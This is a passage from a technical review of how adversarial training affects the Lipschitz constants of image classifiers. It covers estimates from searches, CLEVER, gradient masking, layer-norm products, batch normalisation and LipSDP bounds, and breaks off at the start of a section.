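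Constants from different rows aren't comparable because the search radius and image size differ between datasets. A Restricted ImageNet image has 12,288 pixel values, four times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and an ℓ∞ perturbation can change all of them at once. Multiplying each constant by its search radius removes part of the difference and gives the implied change in the logits at the edge of the ball. For the standardly trained networks, this change ranges from 2.3 on the larger MNIST network to 161 on Restricted ImageNet, while for the adversarially trained networks it ranges from 0.5 to 1.4. Adversarial training seems to reduce the change to about one unit regardless of how large it was, so the size of the reduction depends mostly on how steep the standardly trained network was.

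TRADES with a penalty weight of 6 gave an even smaller constant in every case. Its training penalty is close to what the search measures, so one would expect a low constant. Increasing the weight from 1 to 3 and then to 6 lowered the constant every time. With a weight of 1, the TRADES constant was higher than that of ordinary adversarial training in four of the five cases, and on Restricted ImageNet it was 2,144.66, more than seven times as high.

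All of these figures come from single training runs. The SVHN results give an idea of how much a second run might differ. The first version of the paper reported a constant of 13.03 for adversarial training, and the final version has 16.51 in two tables but still 13.03 in a third. The clean accuracies beside the two values differ (92.45% and 91.68%), so the values probably come from two separately trained networks, one with a constant 27% higher than the other's. A 27% difference between two training methods could therefore be chance, but a 9-fold difference is very unlikely to be.

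Dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, had mixed effects. On SVHN it lowered the constant of the adversarially trained network from 16.51 to 11.68, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the constant from 26.23 to 31.59. With TRADES, dropout lowered the constant on both datasets, from 13.05 to 8.13 on CIFAR-10 at a weight of 6. Yang and colleagues write at one point that dropout lowers the constant for all methods, but their CIFAR-10 result for adversarial training contradicts this.

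### Where a smaller constant doesn't mean more robustness

Yang and colleagues trained networks with three other methods. Gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient at each training image. Local linearity regularisation uses the penalty of Qin and colleagues, which keeps the loss close to its linear approximation. Robust self-training, in the form they used, minimises the loss on the clean image plus λ times the worst-case loss within the attack radius.

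They tested every network with a second attack as well. The multi-targeted attack tries to push the logit of each wrong class in turn above that of the correct class, and it takes 20 smaller steps. These are the results for CIFAR-10, in order of measured constant:

| Training method | Measured constant | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
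| TRADES, weight 6 | 13.05 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 46.1% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 20.67 | 85.1% | 39.6% | 38.2% |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 22.42 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 44.5% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 23.15 | 84.6% | 40.9% | 39.3% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.80 | 83.9% | 41.8% | 40.1% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.5% | 43.5% | 42.1% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 28.01 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 42.2% |
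| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 80.7% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 94.68 | 91.4% | 22.1% | 14.6% |
| Standard training | 425.71 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The results broadly support their conclusion that smoother networks tend to be more robust. The network with the highest constant has no robustness, and the one with the lowest has the most. Among the networks in between, the constant predicts robustness poorly. Gradient regularisation gave a constant only 9% higher than adversarial training did, but half the robust accuracy. Local linearity regularisation gave a constant more than three times as high as gradient regularisation did, yet the two networks were about equally robust to PGD.

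Among five networks with robust accuracies around 40%, robust accuracy under both attacks rises with the measured constant, the reverse of the expected ranking. These are the three networks from robust self-training, the adversarially trained one, and TRADES with a weight of 1, with constants from 20.67 to 28.01. This comparison excludes TRADES with weights of 3 and 6. The differences among the five are small and each comes from a single run, so they may be noise. Either way, they don't support choosing between two robust networks by their measured constants.

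The other image sets have similar exceptions. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with a weight of 1 had a constant of 2,144.66 and a robust accuracy of 79.9%, while gradient regularisation had a constant of 886.75 and a robust accuracy of 62.1%. On the small MNIST network, TRADES with a weight of 6 had the smallest constant but was less robust than the adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was also lower, at 97.5% compared with 99.3%, so the penalty probably made the network too smooth to separate the digits well.

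The result for gradient regularisation may be due to smaller margins, which would make the network easier to attack at the same Lipschitz constant. The network fitted even its training images less well (94.9% clean accuracy, compared with 99.8% for adversarial training), which is consistent with smaller margins. A less likely explanation is that the search missed more of the true maximum on this network than on the adversarially trained one. The multi-targeted attack lowered its robust accuracy by only about two points more than PGD did, and a network with misleading gradients would usually lose more. Yang and colleagues don't report the margins, so their results can't establish which explanation is right.

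### Other forms of adversarial training

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* applies the same formula to six networks, all trained on CIFAR-10 with some form of adversarial training. The paper's own method, SEAT, trains on single-step attacks with a penalty on the linearity error. RS-FGSM is FGSM training with a random starting step, and GAT is another single-step method.

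| Training method | Ratio after minimising | Ratio after maximising | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 8.9 | 106.9 | 49.4% |
| SEAT | 19.5 | 254.5 | 53.1% |
| GAT | 21.5 | 266.3 | 43.5% |
| GradAlign | 20.2 | 267.4 | 47.2% |
| Adversarial training | 22.1 | 282.1 | 44.2% |
| RS-FGSM | 414.0 | 2,878.5 | 0.0% |

The two columns of ratios don't bracket the average local constant, although the paper calls them a lower bound and an upper bound. The second column comes from searching for the largest ratio, so it is a lower estimate of that constant, like the values of Yang and colleagues. The first column comes from searching for the smallest ratio, but the search doesn't reach the true minimum, which is zero near almost any image. A network with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs always has directions in which a small enough step leaves the logits unchanged, unless the image lies exactly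 on a kink.

The RS-FGSM network's largest ratio in the table was about ten times that of the ordinary adversarially trained network. It had no robust accuracy left, so it had evidently suffered catastrophic overfitting. This fits the earlier calculation that a large linearity error implies a large local constant. Training on adversarial examples therefore lowers the constant only if the attacks used in training are strong enough.

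The other five networks show the same weak link between constant and robustness as the CIFAR-10 networks of Yang and colleagues. The SEAT network is the most robust in the table, but the TRADES network has a constant less than half as large, even though the paper describes SEAT as also producing the smoothest classifier. In a separate test, raising the strength of SEAT's penalty from 0 to 0.5 increased robust accuracy from 46.3% to 52.5% but reduced the largest ratio by only 9%, from 286.6 to 260.1.

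The absolute size of a measured constant also means little outside its own paper. Yang and colleagues reported 26.23 for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and here the same formula gives 282.1. They used a wide 40-layer network, while the network here has 18 layers, and the search details and pixel scaling may also differ. This ten-fold gap is nearly as large as the one Yang and colleagues found between standard and adversarial training, so it would be a mistake to compare a standard network's constant from one paper with an adversarially trained network's constant from another.

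### CLEVER

A search can give only the largest ratio it has found. In 2018, Weng and colleagues introduced CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which samples gradients at random points and extrapolates from them to a maximum that no sample has reached. According to a survey by Luo and colleagues, the method aims to estimate, without running an attack, how large a perturbation must be to change the prediction.

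CLEVER uses the rule that divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant, and applies it to each wrong class separately. Let c be the predicted class for an image x₀, j any other class, and L_j the local Lipschitz constant of the difference f_c − f_j. No perturbation smaller than

min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀)) / L_j

can therefore change the prediction, provided that it stays inside the ball in which L_j applies. The constant L_j is the largest gradient norm of f_c − f_j in the ball, in the norm that matches the attack.

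CLEVER estimates L_j in this way:

1. Draw a batch of random points in the ball around x₀.
2. Calculate the gradient norm of f_c − f_j at each point, and keep the largest in the batch.
3. Repeat with many batches, which gives a list of maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list.
5. Take the upper end-point of the fitted distribution as the estimate of L_j.

The fourth step uses a theorem from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For very large samples, the distribution of the suitably rescaled maximum can approach only one of three families: the Gumbel, the Fréchet or the reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end-point, so it suits a quantity with a largest possible value, such as the gradient norm of a ReLU network.

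CLEVER differs from the search of Yang and colleagues in three ways. It uses gradients from throughout the ball, so it estimates the constant over all pairs of points in the ball, whereas the search fixes one point at the image. It also divides the margin by the constant to get a distance that rescaling the logits doesn't affect. Finally, its estimate of L_j is an extrapolation and can be too high or too low, whereas the search's estimate never exceeds the true value.

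The extrapolation works only if the samples are representative of the steepest parts of the ball. Suppose the gradient norm is between 0 and 10 in almost the whole ball, but 100 in a region that takes up one millionth of it. Half a million random samples would miss that region about 61% of the time. The sampled maxima and the fitted distribution would then both end just below 10. With a margin of 2, CLEVER would give a lower bound of 0.2 on the perturbation an attacker needs, while the true constant gives a bound of only 0.02.

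### Gradient masking

Ian Goodfellow made a related objection to CLEVER in 2018. He argued that gradient masking, already known to make attacks look weaker than they are, also makes CLEVER overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a network. If the gradients at the sampled points are small but uninformative, CLEVER underestimates the Lipschitz constant.

As an extreme example, suppose a network first rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1. The output is constant between rounding thresholds, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER would therefore estimate the Lipschitz constant as zero, which would imply that no perturbation can change the prediction. But moving a pixel from 0.149 to 0.151 changes the rounded value from 0.1 to 0.2, fifty times as much as the pixel itself moved. An arbitrarily small step across the threshold produces the same change,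 so the function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Weng and colleagues replied later in 2018 by extending CLEVER with backward pass differentiable approximation, a technique from the literature on attacks. It runs the network unchanged but replaces the derivative of the masking step with that of a smooth approximation. For the rounding network, the approximation could be the function that leaves each pixel unchanged, whose slope is 1. The sampled gradients then describe the network behind the rounding. This works when the masking comes from a separate component that the evaluator knows about, but not when training itself has distorted the loss and made its gradients misleading, as in catastrophic overfitting, because there is then no separate component whose derivative can be replaced.

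Yang and colleagues' search is less exposed to the problem because it compares the outputs at two points, so it registers any jump between them. However, it follows gradients, so it can still fail when they give no useful direction.

Masking could account for the difference between standard and adversarial training only if the search greatly underestimated the largest output change on the adversarially trained networks but not on the standardly trained ones. The underestimate would have to be a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on Restricted ImageNet.

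A stronger attack usually reveals gradient masking. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy was only 1.4 points lower under the multi-targeted attack than under PGD, while the network trained with local linearity regularisation lost 7.5 points, or a third of its robust accuracy. PGD had therefore found most of the adversarial examples for the adversarially trained network. The Lipschitz search uses the same number and size of steps as PGD.

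The RS-FGSM network in the SEAT comparison more directly tests whether gradient masking easily fools the search. This network underwent catastrophic overfitting, which is a case of gradient masking, so if masking easily fooled the search, the measured ratio should have been small. Instead, it was by far the largest in the table.

Attacks that don't use gradients offer a third check, with less clear results. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* tests several networks with Square, an attack that only queries the network's outputs. For TRADES, robust accuracy was 52.1% under Square and 49.0% under PGD, so the attack that used gradients was stronger, as expected. For ordinary adversarial training, it was 37.9% under Square and 43.9% under PGD, which would normally suggest gradient masking. But the same paper reports 43.4% for that method under AutoAttack, a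 set of four attacks that includes Square. Accuracy against the whole set can't be higher than accuracy against Square alone unless the attack settings differed, so the two figures probably come from different networks or different tests.

Masking is unlikely to explain gaps of this size, though it may well distort comparisons between networks whose constants differ by a few tens of per cent. Only an upper bound on the adversarially trained network's constant could rule out masking as the explanation, and a search can't provide one.

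### Work from 2025 and 2026

No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to run such a search on both standardly and adversarially trained versions of the same network. The measurements by Yang and colleagues and those in the SEAT paper are all on convolutional networks. The same reductions may not appear in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches through attention.

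Recent papers tend to measure only one side of the comparison, or a different kind of robust training. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) replaces selected ReLU units with linear functions to make a network easier to verify. It reports an ℓ∞ local constant of 65.95 for an adversarially trained convolutional network and 20.82 for one with certified training, which minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 80.1% to 61.5%, but raised the share of images with a proof of robustness from 36.7% to 49.5%. The grafted network had the smallest constant, 16.63, with 71.1% clean accuracy and proofs of robustness for 52.0% of images. A network can therefore be considerably smoother than adversarial training makes it, but the comparison doesn't include a standardly trained network, so it doesn't show how much adversarial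 training reduces the constant.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* does include a standardly trained network. Its robust counterpart, however, was trained with a penalty on the Jacobian instead of on adversarial examples.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, use sampled ratios during training. They add Gaussian noise to the training images and penalise the network whenever its internal representation of an image moves by more than a chosen multiple of the noise's size. On MNIST, their best combination kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2, while networks without the penalty failed almost completely. Sampling random noise takes much less computation than an adversarial search, but the noise rarely points in the direction that a network stretches most. A network can satisfy the constraint at every sampled point and still violate it elsewhere,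 so Khan and colleagues call the robustness they measured empirical, not certified.

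## The norms of individual layers

Another approach is to calculate each layer's operator norm, the most the layer can stretch its input, from the network's weights, without images or an attack. Adversarially trained networks have layer norms about as large as those of standardly trained networks, and sometimes larger, so they are no smoother by this measure. This is compatible with the much smaller constants that searches find near images, because a network's sensitivity depends on how its layers combine.

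### Calculating a layer's norm

For a fully connected layer with weight matrix W, the ℓ∞ operator norm is the largest row sum of absolute weights. Each row produces one output. If a row is (2, −1, 0.5), moving each input by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by 0.35, which is 3.5 times the change in each input. The ℓ1 operator norm is the largest column sum of absolute weights.

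The ℓ2 norm is the largest singular value of W and has no such formula. Researchers usually estimate it with power iteration, which Roth and colleagues compared with PGD, but apply it to W instead of the Jacobian. If W stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, a vector that starts halfway between them has components in the ratio 9 to 1 after one round. W stretches this new vector by 2.98, close to the true value of 3.

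A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image. Each output pixel is a weighted sum of the pixels under the kernel, so the convolution is linear and can be written as a matrix. With 3 × 3 kernels, 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 32 × 32 pixels, the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536, but its nonzero entries are all copies of only 36,864 weights.

Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, show how to get the ℓ∞ norm from the kernel alone:

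‖conv‖∞ = max over output channels i of the sum of |K| over all the weights that feed channel i

An output pixel away from the border uses each of its channel's weights once. A pixel at the border uses fewer, because some weights fall on the zeros that pad the image, so its absolute row sum can't be larger. For an edge detector with 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight surrounding positions, the norm is 16.

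The formula is also faster than power iteration. For a layer with 256 input and 512 output channels, a hundred calculations took 0.009 seconds with the formula and 59 seconds with power iteration. The two norms can rank layers differently, although Liang and Huang treat them as equivalent for practical purposes. In the 64-channel example, each row and column has at most 576 nonzero entries, which only guarantees that the norms are within a factor of √576 = 24 of each other.

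### Multiplying the norms

If the first layer stretches a change by at most 3 and the second by at most 2, together they stretch it by at most 6. ReLU units never enlarge a change. The global Lipschitz constant of a plain chain of layers is therefore at most the product of their norms:

L(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the bound on the block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the product of the norms of the layers inside it.

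The product of the layer norms is often far higher than the network's Lipschitz constant. In *CLIP*, Bungert, Raab and colleagues (2021) call it a very imprecise approximation. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) give a simple example in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into (x, −x) and has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, and the second adds the two values and has a norm of 2. The product is therefore 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network can compute |x| with a product below 2.

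The product can also be wrong by any amount. Take positive numbers a and b, and let

f(x) = b·ReLU(ax) − b·ReLU(ax)

The product of the layer norms can be large even when a network's Lipschitz constant is zero. One example is a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. The first layer has weights (a, a) and an ℓ∞ norm of a, and the second has weights (b, −b) and an ℓ∞ norm of 2b. The hidden units cancel, so the output is always zero and the Lipschitz constant is zero, but with a = b = 1,000 the product of the norms is 2 million. The same thing can happen in a network that does something useful. If the second layer's weights are changed to (b, −(b − 1/a)), the network computes ReLU(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the product is still 1,999,999.

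Liang and Huang prove the general point with a different construction, in which one layer passes on only the values that the next layer multiplies by zero. (They also prove that a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large global constant.)

The norm of a single layer is even less informative than the product of all the layers' norms. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. The product also stays the same, but both layers' norms change tenfold.

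### Layer norms after adversarial training

Liang and Huang compared layer norms in four convolutional networks: VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF. They trained each one on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and with three adversarial methods. These were ordinary PGD adversarial training, TRADES and adversarial logit pairing, which penalizes differences between the logits for an image and for its attacked version. After training, they calculated the ℓ∞ norm of every layer and plotted the distributions.

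The layers of the adversarially trained networks had norms similar to or larger than those of the standardly trained networks. In the paper's main text, ResNet and SENet are described as having especially large norms after adversarial training, but in the appendix's layer-by-layer comparison, the networks highlighted are RegNet and SENet. The paper plots the results but doesn't give a table of values or the product of each network's layer norms, so it is hard to say how large the differences are.

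The increase isn't surprising in light of the linear example, where adversarial training at a large radius produced bigger weights than standard training did.

According to Liang and Huang, large layer norms would be harmful only if they produced a large global constant, which in turn produced large local constants near the data, which then changed predictions. The cancellation example is a counterexample to the first step, and a network that is steep only far from the data is a counterexample to the second. Liang and Huang's comparison shows that adversarial training can make a network robust without reducing its layer norms. They did not measure these networks' local constants, so the paper doesn't directly show large norms and small local constants in the same network.

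### Shrinking the norms directly

Liang and Huang also ran the converse experiment. They trained the same four architectures on unmodified images and shrank the layer norms in three ways:

- Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights.
- Singular value clipping lowers every singular value above a chosen limit to that limit.
- Norm decay, their own method, adds the average ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of the layers to the loss.

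For a convolution, the ℓ∞ version of norm decay acts only on the weights of the output channel with the largest sum. Which channel this is may change from one update to the next, so the method averages its gradients over several steps to keep training stable.

Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was practically zero at ε = 4/255 and 8/255 for every method and strength. The researchers saw an effect only when they reduced the radius to 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy at that radius, with clean accuracy in brackets, for weight decay of 0.01, clipping at 0.5 and norm decay of 0.01.

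| Network | No regularisation | Weight decay | Clipping | ℓ1 norm decay | ℓ∞ norm decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% (90.4%) | 56.3% (91.6%) | 48.8% (87.6%) | 56.5% (88.1%) | 56.9% (91.8%) |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% (93.2%) | 28.2% (94.3%) | 35.2% (93.6%) | 24.5% (92.5%) | 20.0% (93.0%) |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% (93.1%) | 23.5% (94.2%) | 30.5% (93.8%) | 33.6% (92.3%) | 28.6% (93.0%) |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% (91.8%) | 23.7% (93.6%) | 27.7% (93.9%) | 29.2% (93.7%) | 23.2% (93.4%) |

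All 16 regularised networks in the table were less robust than the unregularised ones, although clean accuracy rose in 10 of them. Milder settings had mixed effects. Across the 64 combinations of network, method and strength in the paper's main results, robust accuracy fell in 42 and rose in 22. It fell in every case for RegNet, but rose in more than half the cases for ResNet.

The pattern is less consistent at the strongest settings, which appear only in the appendix. Clipping ResNet's singular values at 0.1 gave 44.1% robust accuracy, more than any other setting for that network. The strongest ℓ1 norm decay raised SENet's robust accuracy to 42.3% but lowered its clean accuracy to 78.0%. So the experiment is good evidence that shrinking layer norms doesn't replace adversarial training, but weak evidence that smaller norms make networks easier to attack.

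Liang and Huang suggest that limiting the weights leaves the network less freedom to become smooth near the data, because it has to use its remaining freedom to classify clean images correctly. That's possible, but they didn't test it. A simpler reason to expect little benefit is that shrinking a layer may only rescale the logits.

Norm penalties help in some settings. Huster and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its two layer norms. The penalty increased the radius within which they could prove that predictions wouldn't change. Stronger penalties reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped increasing this radius. Adding layers brought little or no benefit.

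CLIP, a method by Bungert and colleagues, searches for pairs of inputs with a large ratio of output change to input change, and penalises that ratio during training instead of using layer norms. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), networks trained with CLIP withstood noise and attacks better than networks with a penalty on the weights.

### The effect of batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks apply batch normalisation after each convolution. For every channel, it subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ, then multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant β:

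output = γ · (input − μ)/σ + β

Once training has finished, μ and σ are fixed, so the step stretches each channel by |γ|/σ.

Suppose a channel's kernel has an absolute sum of 2, with σ = 0.5 and γ = 1. Together, the convolution and the normalisation stretch differences between inputs by a factor of at most 2 × 1/0.5 = 4. If the kernel becomes ten times larger, its sum rises to 20 and σ rises to 5, so the combined factor is still 4. The network computes the same function, apart from a tiny effect of the constant that software adds to prevent division by zero. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the network's sensitivity from the kernel's norm alone.

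The meaningful quantity is the norm of the convolution and its normalisation taken together:

max over channels i of (|γᵢ|/σᵢ) × (sum of |K| for channel i)

Multiplying the separate norms of a convolution and its normalisation layer can give a much larger number than the norm of the two combined. Suppose one channel has a kernel sum of 10 and a normalisation factor of 0.1, and another has a kernel sum of 1 and a factor of 1. Each channel stretches its input by a factor of at most 1 overall, but the separate norms are 10 and 1, so their product is 10. Eight such pairs in a row would inflate the bound by a factor of 100 million.

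It isn't clear whether the comparison between standard and adversarial training includes the normalisation factors. Liang and Huang write only that they calculated the norms of all layers. They give the norm of a batch normalisation layer in their appendix, but for the regularisation experiments. Even if the plots include these layers, they show each one separately from its convolution. The results therefore can't establish that the combined norms, or the product bound, are as large under adversarial training as under standard training.

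The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, may also have affected the comparison. The adversarial runs started with a rate of 0.1 and the regularisation experiments with 0.01, but the paper doesn't specify the rate for the standard networks in the comparison. With batch normalisation, rescaling a kernel doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the kernel. Each plain gradient step therefore increases the kernel's norm, by Pythagoras' theorem, and larger steps increase it more. If the standard networks used the lower rate, that alone could have given their kernels smaller norms.

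Batch normalisation also complicates the regularisation experiments. When Liang and Huang shrank the kernels, the norms of the batch normalisation layers sometimes exploded, apparently in compensation. They therefore repeated the norm decay runs with the norm of every batch normalisation layer capped at 5. With ℓ∞ norm decay of 0.001, the cap changed robust accuracy at 1/255 by between −4.5 and +2.4 points, depending on the network. With ℓ1 norm decay of 0.01, ResNet's clean accuracy was 10.4%, about what guessing would give.

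This check rules out the explanation that batch normalisation undid the regularisation. But a cap of 5 is still generous. If each of VGG-11's eight convolutions has its own normalisation layer, these layers alone could amplify a change by a factor of up to 5⁸, or about 390,000. The experiment shows that moderate limits on every layer don't make a network robust, but it doesn't test limits tight enough to give a useful product bound.

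Very tight limits on layer norms can also cause problems. Liang and Huang tested an existing CIFAR-10 network whose convolutions all have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1. Its clean accuracy was 72.2%, but its robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 was 8.4%, compared with 59.5% for the best networks of the time. This test is hard for a network designed around the ℓ2 norm, because changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. Even a network with an ℓ2 constant of 1 needs a wide margin to withstand that change.

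### Other comparisons of layer norms

Research on generalisation provides more evidence that adversarial training doesn't shrink the weights. An adversarially trained network can have nearly 100% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on test images, and several researchers have tried to explain this gap using weight norms. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound on the gap that grows with the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (each the square root of the sum of a weight matrix's squared entries). In the paper's experiments, adversarially trained networks had larger weight norms than standardly trained ones, and larger norms were associated with larger gaps.

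This agrees with the finding of Liang and Huang, but a larger Frobenius norm doesn't always mean a larger operator norm. For example, the 100 × 100 identity matrix has an operator norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10. If training spreads the weights over more directions, the Frobenius norm can rise while the operator norm stays the same.

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use a measure that includes the ℓ2 operator norms. They call it spectral complexity:

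Φ = (product of all ‖Wᵢ‖₂²) × (sum of all ‖Wᵢ‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖₂²)

The first factor is the square of the product bound on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, so small differences in layer norms compound. If each of ten layers has a norm 20% larger, the product bound is about 6 times larger and the first factor about 38 times larger.

Their bound on the robust generalisation gap differs from an earlier bound for standard training only in adding the attack radius to the size of the largest input, which makes little difference at small radii. They conclude that differences in spectral complexity probably contribute to the much larger gap after adversarial training, and cite earlier experiments in which adversarial training increased spectral complexity considerably. The two papers share three authors, so these results aren't fully independent.

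If large norms do widen the gap, limiting them during adversarial training might help. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) proposes this, using a method for calculating the ℓ2 norm of convolutions with any stride and padding. The adversarial examples provide the robustness, and the limit on the norms is meant to help it carry over to new images.

*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) gives a possible reason why large layer norms and small local constants can coexist. It compared the feature maps (the outputs of individual channels) of standardly and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. After adversarial training, more of the maps were near-copies of one another, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Near-copies would allow large weights to cancel, much as the second layer in the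 cancellation example can subtract one hidden unit from the other because the two are exact copies.

More channels were also active almost everywhere, for every image. A ReLU unit that is always on passes its input through unchanged, so where all the units between two layers stay on, the layers act as the single matrix W₂W₁. The norm of that matrix can be far smaller than the product of the two layers' norms. Carletti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may couple feature maps to keep the network smooth locally. This remains a conjecture, because they measured neither layer norms nor Lipschitz constants, and nearly identical feature maps could equally well reinforce one another.

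The paper on Rademacher complexity first appeared in 2022, though it has a version dated 2026. No comparison that first appeared in 2025 or 2026 seems to measure layer norms after both standard and adversarial training, or to combine each convolution with its batch normalisation before measuring the norms.

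## Guaranteed upper bounds and exact values

The product of layer norms is a guaranteed upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, but it ignores how the layers combine. Three other methods account for this. LipSDP bounds the global ℓ2 constant, bound propagation bounds the ℓ∞ constant near a given input, and mixed-integer programming computes a local constant exactly. Researchers have compared training methods using LipSDP and mixed-integer programming. Both comparisons found smaller values after adversarial training, but they used very small networks, and the papers show the values only in plots.

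### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP. It needs only the network's weights and the range of slopes that its activation function can have. For a ReLU, the slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by Δv and its output by Δz, then Δz lies between 0 and Δv, which is the same as saying that

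Δz · (Δv − Δz) ≥ 0

LipSDP keeps this one fact about each unit and ignores everything else, including the biases, which determine where the unit switches on. It then looks for the smallest ρ for which the following expression is never positive, whatever the changes in the input and the hidden units:

‖output change‖² − ρ · ‖input change‖² + sum over hidden units of 2λᵢ · Δzᵢ · (Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ)

The multipliers λᵢ can be any nonnegative numbers. In the real network the sum is never negative, so the first two terms together can't be positive. The output therefore changes by at most √ρ times the input change, which makes √ρ an upper bound on the global ℓ2 constant. Minimizing ρ over the multipliers is a semidefinite program, and standard solvers can find its global optimum.

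For the network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), LipSDP gives a tighter bound than the product of the layer norms. Both layers have an ℓ2 norm of √2, so the product is 2. If x rises by 1, the first unit's output rises by at most 1 and the second's falls by at most 1, so their sum changes by at most 1. LipSDP gives exactly this bound, with both multipliers equal to 1.

The program does less well on the network b·ReLU(ax) − b·ReLU(ax), whose output is always zero. The two hidden units are identical and always switch together, but the program allows one to have slope 1 while the other has slope 0, so its bound is ab. With a = b = 1,000, the bound is 1 million, half the product of the layer norms, although the true constant is zero.

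This version, which uses one multiplier per unit, is called LipSDP-Neuron. LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which is faster but gives a looser bound. For one hidden layer of 500 units, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 3. For 3,000 units, they took about 12 and 8 minutes.

Fazlyab and colleagues also used LipSDP-Neuron to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each, which took about 12 minutes. They split the network into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece separately and multiplied the bounds. This method has the same weakness as the product bound wherever two pieces meet.

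### An error in the most accurate version

LipSDP-Network, the third version, adds a multiplier for every pair of units. It assumes that the difference between two units' output changes, divided by the difference between their input changes, stays within the slope limits of a single unit. Pauli, Koch and colleagues showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) that this is false. Suppose one ReLU's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first input rises by 0.5 more than the second, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1.

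The error can make the bound meaningless. Pauli and colleagues built a network with two hidden units that closely follows a cosine curve, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1, but LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number, however small, as an upper bound on that constant. The proof still holds for LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer.

The evidence that LipSDP's bounds are tight also has a problem. On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron came very close to what they call the naive lower bound, the norm of the product of the weight matrices. This is the size of the network's slope when every unit is on, but a ReLU network may have no input that turns every unit on. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. A LipSDP bound close to this norm can therefore be well above the true constant.

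### LipSDP bounds after robust training

Fazlyab and colleagues compared standard training on MNIST with two robust training procedures, PGD-Train and LP-Train. PGD-Train is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. LP-Train, by Kolter and Wong, is certified training that bounds the worst-case loss using a linear programming relaxation.

Fazlyab and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer and at least 95% clean accuracy. They used two attack radii for each robust method. Both robust methods gave lower LipSDP bounds than standard training, and they describe the decrease as significant.

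This is the most direct certified evidence that adversarial training lowers the global constant, but it has two weaknesses. The paper doesn't state which version of LipSDP produced the bounds, and if it was LipSDP-Network, they may not be upper bounds. The comparison also doesn't hold accuracy fixed, and a network that fits the data poorly can have a small Lipschitz constant. The constant is zero, for example, if the network gives every image the same logits. In a related experiment with 50 hidden units and a fixed number of epochs, raising the attack radius eventually lowered both the clean accuracy and the bound, at about the same radii. Some of the decrease could therefore come from fitting the data less well.

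The result is more surprising because the robust methods defended against ℓ∞ perturbations, while LipSDP bounds the ℓ2 constant. In the linear example, adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks raised the ℓ2 constant when the margin stayed the same. A lower ℓ2 bound on MNIST could mean that the adversarially trained networks also had smaller margins, but the comparison of bounds doesn't take margins into account.

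### Bounding the Jacobian over a ball

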